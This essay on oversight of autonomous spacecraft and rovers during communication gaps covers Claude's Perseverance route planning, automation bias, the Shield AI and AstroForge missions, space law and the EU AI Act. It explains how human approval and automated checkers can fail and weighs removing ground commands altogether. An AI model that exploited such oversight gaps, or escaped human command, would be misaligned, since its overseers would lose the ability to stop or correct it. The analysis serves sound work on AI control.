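Suppose the rover reaches its outcrop and finds an unusual dark film on the layered rock. The scientists would want to study the film for weeks before anyone touched it, but the mandate says only that the rover may drill layered rock, so it drills through the film. Tracing succeeds because two teams signed the mandate knowing what the drill would do to rock, but tracking fails because the rover didn't respond to a reason that mattered to those teams.

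Tracing can also fail while tracking succeeds. The rover might choose a safe route for sensible reasons, even though the newly appointed manager who signed its mandate had no training or time to read it and so didn't understand what it authorized.

The conditions don't specify how closely a system must track people's reasons, and those people may disagree. For example, the driving team may want the rover to avoid a slope that the science team wants it to climb. The mandate can settle such a conflict in advance only if somebody has noticed it.

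### Claude's route for Perseverance

The two drives that AI planned for NASA's Perseverance rover in December 2025 show control at all three times. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, planned the routes on Earth. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), it used orbital images and slope data to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints, where the rover takes up new instructions. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

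Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude assembled the route from ten-metre segments, revised its own waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then ran the plan through the simulation they use every day, which modelled over 500,000 variables to predict the rover's positions and any hazards.

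Anthropic reports that engineers reviewed Claude's route and made minor changes before sending it to Mars. At one point, the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Ground-level pictures, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. The summary at the top of JPL's announcement describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", which may be true of the first draft but is misleading about the plan that went to Mars.

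This small correction is better evidence of real oversight than the 500,000 variables, which indicate the size of the simulation but not whether it could have found this problem. If a simulator uses the same incomplete map as the planner, the simulated rover can drive safely over sand that isn't on the map. The drivers improved the plan because they had information the planner lacked. Reviewers with only the orbital images might have approved the original route.

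Once the drive began, the rover's navigation software steered around obstacles between the waypoints without human input. Anthropic gives the distance to Mars at the time as 362 million kilometres, which a signal takes 20 minutes to cross. The second drive lasted two and a half hours, at an average of about 98 metres an hour. If something had gone wrong, the rover would have travelled roughly another 66 metres during the 40 minutes needed for the news to reach Earth and a "stop" command to return, even if the link was open and the engineers reacted instantly.

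After the drive, the engineers could examine those choices with a tool called Caspian. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes an animation that shows the wheel tracks, the terrain as the rover measured it and the alternative paths the rover was considering at each moment. The rover's planners use it to see why the software chose one path over the others. The animation covers the rover's decisions between waypoints, but not Claude's reasons for placing the waypoints where it did.

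Two successful drives totalling 456 metres are too few to estimate how often such plans fail. Human plans fail too. In 2009, the rover Spirit got permanently stuck in sand on a route that human drivers had planned, even though they had a regular link to it. They spent months trying to free it, but oversight at contact couldn't help because no available command could get it out.

### When approval becomes a formality

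Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers estimate using Claude will halve the time it takes to plan a route. They can spend the time saved on more drives or on better checks. But reviewers who see one good plan after another may stop looking closely. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

An approval record won't reveal whether the approver reviewed the plan. If 2% of plans contain a serious flaw, someone who approves every plan without reading it is right 98% of the time. The log can show that a driver signed at 16:05 and perhaps which images that driver opened, but Zhao lists what the approver understood among the things that even complete records can't establish.

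A team can test its reviewers by giving them plans with deliberate flaws, through a copy of the review system that can't send anything to Mars. If reviewers who don't know which plans are tests catch only 12 of 30 flaws, their approval offers little protection. If they catch all 30, the team can be fairly confident that they miss no more than about 10% of flaws like these. The flaws have to be realistic, because reviewers who catch an obvious flaw, such as a route over a cliff, may still miss subtler ones.

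Reviewers, like designers who grant broad permissions, have an incentive to avoid visible delays. Managers can reduce this pressure by preparing a modest backup task for each day, such as taking photographs, so that a refusal doesn't leave the rover idle.

Some systems act too often for people to approve each action. Shield AI (2026), a defence technology company, reports that a satellite in low Earth orbit executed 189 commands from its AI pilot, Hivemind, in 24 hours, or about one every seven and a half minutes. A person with a single ten-minute contact that day would have had about three seconds to review each command.

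Separate software called SAFE approved the commands instead. This resembles the gate between a planner and its motors, but Shield AI says that Hivemind worked with SAFE on the optimization. If the approving software helps make the plan, it may share the plan's mistakes. The number of approvals also doesn't show how strict the check was. It would be more useful to know how many commands SAFE refused, and whether it refused the unsafe ones that testers had planted.

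### Situations nobody foresaw

People still have an advantage when something unexpected happens and there is time to think. In November 2026, Caltech announced that its robot ASTRA had assembled a section of an antenna frame in orbit from loose parts. *Caltech's ASTRA robot built a truss bay in orbit. What's next?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the assembly sequence ran into trouble, and engineers on Earth had to find the cause and send a workaround. The robot added one section to the two in place at launch, and the full design needs 11.

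ASTRA could wait for its instructions. For a system that can't, the designers might add a rule that it should stop and request instructions when it encounters something unfamiliar. The rule works only if the software can detect what is unfamiliar, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the rover's software flags 80% of strange rocks and 5% of ordinary ones. If the rover passes 1,000 rocks and one is strange, it will stop for about 50 ordinary rocks, wasting about 50 days if each stop lasts a day, and it will still have a 20% chance of missing the strange one.

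The same software is much more useful if the rover runs it only before drilling. Over 20 holes in ordinary rock, it causes about one unnecessary wait, and it gives the dark film an 80% chance of surviving until the scientists have seen it. The remaining 20% chance of losing the film is the risk behind the sceptic's narrower claim. Before the communications gap, the scientists have to decide whether to accept that risk or make the rover wait for approval of every hole.

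### AstroForge's mission without commands

AstroForge, an American company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to deliberately create the kind of contact gap that distance makes unavoidable on Mars. Its spacecraft Autonomy-1 is due to launch into Earth orbit in 2027. After it separates from the rocket, it is meant to complete its mission "without a single command from the ground", according to a company statement in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026). Data will travel only from the spacecraft to the ground.

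An AI system called Solo will make the decisions aboard the spacecraft, which will operate COMPASS, a NASA instrument for studying the Sun. Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* describes Solo as a system added to AstroForge's conventional flight software to monitor nearly 2,500 sensors, look for anomalies and decide what to do next.

AstroForge's statement doesn't settle whether Autonomy-1 will carry a command receiver. If it does, the operators could still decide to send commands, even if they don't plan to now. A spacecraft without a receiver would also have a regulatory problem, because the international Radio Regulations require space stations to have equipment that lets people on the ground command them to stop transmitting.

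The company argues for relying less on the ground because communications are limited, ground stations are expensive and specialist teams are needed. Ground control also gets harder as the number of spacecraft grows. According to Clubic, OSIRIS-REx, a NASA mission to an asteroid, had about a hundred operators working in eight-hour shifts. At that ratio, ten such missions would need about a thousand operators.

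Kratos' *Autonomy On Orbit* also predicts that assigning operators to individual satellites will become hard to sustain as fleets grow. It uses the robotics term "fan out" for the number of machines one person can supervise. Halliwell (2026), in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, likewise argues that human operators will find growing fleets increasingly difficult to manage.

### What happened to Odin

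AstroForge also has experience of what happens when ground stations fail. Its spacecraft Odin launched in February 2025 towards an asteroid, and the company soon lost contact with it. Gialich (2025), in *Ground Communications*, writes that multiple ground-station failures severely limited the team's options and possibly ended the mission. (Matt Gialich is AstroForge's chief executive.)

Few commercial antennas can reach deep space, so the company had to arrange to use ten antennas in six countries through five other companies. In Australia, wrong settings prevented any communication for at least the first 45 minutes of the flight. An amplifier in the Azores burned out less than a day before launch, and the station had no spare. A new mobile-phone tower next to one Indian antenna drowned out weak signals. The station in Kentucky could receive signals but had no licence to transmit.

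However, Odin also shows the value of commands from the ground. In *Odin't*, the company's debrief, Snowden explains that the spacecraft's power amplifier was not set to switch on by default. A command from the ground turned it on and briefly established two-way communication. The leading theory in the debrief was that the solar panels hadn't fully opened, a fault that better ground stations alone would not have fixed.

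The company could have avoided the amplifier problem with a different default setting, without using AI. Snowden's lessons for later missions include a radio beacon that starts automatically and coverage by at least two ground stations at start-up. Gialich adds that the company designed its next link around the second-best station so that it wouldn't depend on the best one. These measures make a spacecraft less dependent on any single contact while still letting operators command it.

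### Is it safer to leave out commands?

There is a serious case for removing ground control altogether. The operators' own commands destroyed Viking Lander 1, Phobos 1 and Mars Global Surveyor, and a spacecraft that accepts no commands can't be lost that way. An attacker also can't control it with a stolen command key. A demonstration of autonomy is more convincing without ground control too, since nobody can suspect that engineers quietly corrected the software's mistakes.

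Against this, commands can also save a spacecraft. A mistaken command turned Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth in 2023, but another command turned it back. Suppose c is the chance that a mistaken or hostile command ruins a mission, f is the chance that the mission gets into serious trouble without one, and r is the share of those troubles that a command could fix. Removing commands then improves the mission's chances only if

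c > f × r

Snowden writes that the company had given Odin a 30% chance of success, so f was about 70%. Even if commands could fix only one problem in ten, f × r would be 7%, and bad commands would have to ruin more than 7% of missions before removing commands made sense. For a mature spacecraft with a 5% chance of trouble, that threshold falls to 0.5%. The case for removing commands therefore gets stronger as spacecraft become more reliable, and it is weakest for the first flight of a new kind of control software. The formula leaves out the cost of ground stations and staff, which is a large part of AstroForge's argument.

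It also leaves out harm to others. In Earth orbit, other operators may warn that a satellite is on a collision course. If Autonomy-1 can manoeuvre, a warning that reaches only the ground is useless unless somebody can pass it on.

A compromise would be to keep a receiver that accepts only a few authenticated commands, such as "enter the safe state" and "stop transmitting". If the mission ended without anyone using them, the demonstration would be just as good. A stolen key would still be a risk, but a thief could do less with it. A small team, rather than a hundred operators, could watch the incoming data and book an antenna only in an emergency. AstroForge itself counted "clear and actionable information to operators on the ground" as a mark of successful flight software (Gialich, *Flight Software at AstroForge*). On a mission without commands, operators can act on that information only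 when they build the next spacecraft.

### Shadow mode

Before Autonomy-1, AstroForge plans to test Solo in shadow mode on DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram spacecraft bound for a near-Earth asteroid. In shadow mode, software receives live data and proposes decisions, but the spacecraft does not act on them. Engineers stay in command and can compare Solo's proposals with their own decisions. AstroForge's home page lists both the fourth quarter of 2026 and 2027 for the launch. If the launch slips far into 2027, the company will have little time to learn from the flight before Solo takes over.

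Shadow mode lets people see how the software responds to real data at almost no risk, but it doesn't test how Solo handles the results of its own mistakes, which it must do on Autonomy-1. Suppose Solo proposes switching off a heater at noon and the engineers leave it on. At one o'clock, Solo receives readings from a warm battery instead of the cold one its decision would have produced. When Solo and the engineers disagree, the flight also shows only what happened after the engineers' choice.

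Rare faults may not occur during the test. If Solo makes 1,000 proposals and none is dangerous, up to about three in the next thousand could still be dangerous. DeepSpace-2 and Autonomy-1 also have different jobs in different places, so good decisions on the way to an asteroid are only partial evidence of good decisions when running a solar instrument in Earth orbit.

AstroForge could add an intermediate step in which Solo controls a few low-risk functions while engineers can still take over, much as AEGIS gained its authority on Curiosity in stages.

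### Who answers under space law

States are responsible for damage their spacecraft cause, even when nobody could have stopped it. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. It requires the appropriate state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities.

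Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to provide "continuing supervision" of a company's activity in space, which it can do even when nobody can command the spacecraft. Eurasia Review argues that the article neither prescribes a design for autonomous systems nor requires constant control from Earth. A regulator can set conditions before launch, require regular data during the flight and refuse the company's next licence.

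On Autonomy-1, the regulator could learn from the data that the spacecraft was misbehaving, but it couldn't order the company to correct the problem. The treaty doesn't define supervision precisely enough to settle whether supervision must be able to affect the current mission. If it must, the regulator would have to impose automatic limits before launch, such as a date on which the spacecraft stops transmitting.

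Eurasia Review proposes that space agencies and licensing authorities require the same basic evidence from every mission with consequential autonomous functions. Before launch, the mission would declare:

- which decisions the spacecraft may take by itself
- how its permission expires or shrinks when the facts behind it change
- how engineers have tested the exceptions
- what record the spacecraft will send back

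This would leave countries and companies free to use their own software. It would also give investigators something definite to compare with the spacecraft's behaviour.

Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state must pay compensation for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. The state therefore cannot avoid liability by showing that nobody could have intervened. For damage to another state's spacecraft in space, liability depends on fault, and the dispute would probably be about earlier decisions. The owners of a damaged satellite could ask why the company launched without a way to pass on collision warnings, and whether its tests justified that choice.

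These rules determine which state answers to other states. Investigators have to go through the design and approval records to find the responsible people. For the hypothetical rover, the two teams that signed the mandate answer for its limits, the people who tested the gate answer for their tests, and the mission's managers answer for whether both groups had enough time. Tracing responsibility has failed if each group can say only that it relied on the others.

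### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has more specific rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses such as safety components in the supply of water or electricity, and Annex I covers products already subject to other EU safety laws. The duties in the table fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Duty, in brief | Difficulty during a contact gap |
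|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | It has to record and store them without a link |
| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Remote staff can't override or stop it |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for an appropriate period, normally at least six months | The log may still be on the machine |
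| 26 | The deployer assigns competent, trained people with the authority to oversee the system, monitors it and keeps the logs under its control, normally for at least six months | Staff may see a problem only after contact returns |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the sceptic's view. It says the people overseeing a system should be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and bring it to a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. These requirements apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, and the Act has no special rule for lost communication links.

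An AI safety system at a remote pumping station that supplies drinking water might lose its satellite link for an hour. During that time a stop button at headquarters would not work, so a design that relied only on that button would be hard to defend under Article 14. The provider could add a button at the station and an automatic safe state for when nobody is there. Whether that is enough would depend on the risk and on how quickly someone could reach the station.

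The station would need less than a gigabyte to store six months of logs, at 10,000 entries a day and 512 bytes per entry. But over a link as slow as the small satellite's, most of the entries would have to stay on site until somebody collected them.

Most of the machines in the earlier examples are outside these rules. Neither annex has a category for spacecraft. For cars, drones and ships' equipment, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to the separate EU laws on those products, so Articles 12 and 14 don't apply to them directly. The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the jammed drone is outside its scope. A system that also does civilian work can't rely on that exclusion.

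EU lawmakers have postponed the duties, which were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and August 2027 for the products in Annex I. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

Article 12 also doesn't specify a log format. Two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC, have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging by AI systems, and national standards bodies received a draft for comment in 2025. The standard could help companies record events consistently, but the quality of the evidence would still depend on who writes the records. Zhao found that the drafts available in 2026 on logging and related subjects describe what a system should record or make possible, but don't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

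A remote system's audit log would be more useful if each entry for an important action included the time of the last authenticated contact. If a rover drilled at 14:00 and its last contact ended at noon, a reviewer would know that nobody on Earth could have reacted to anything it found in those two hours, and could focus on what people knew and decided before noon.
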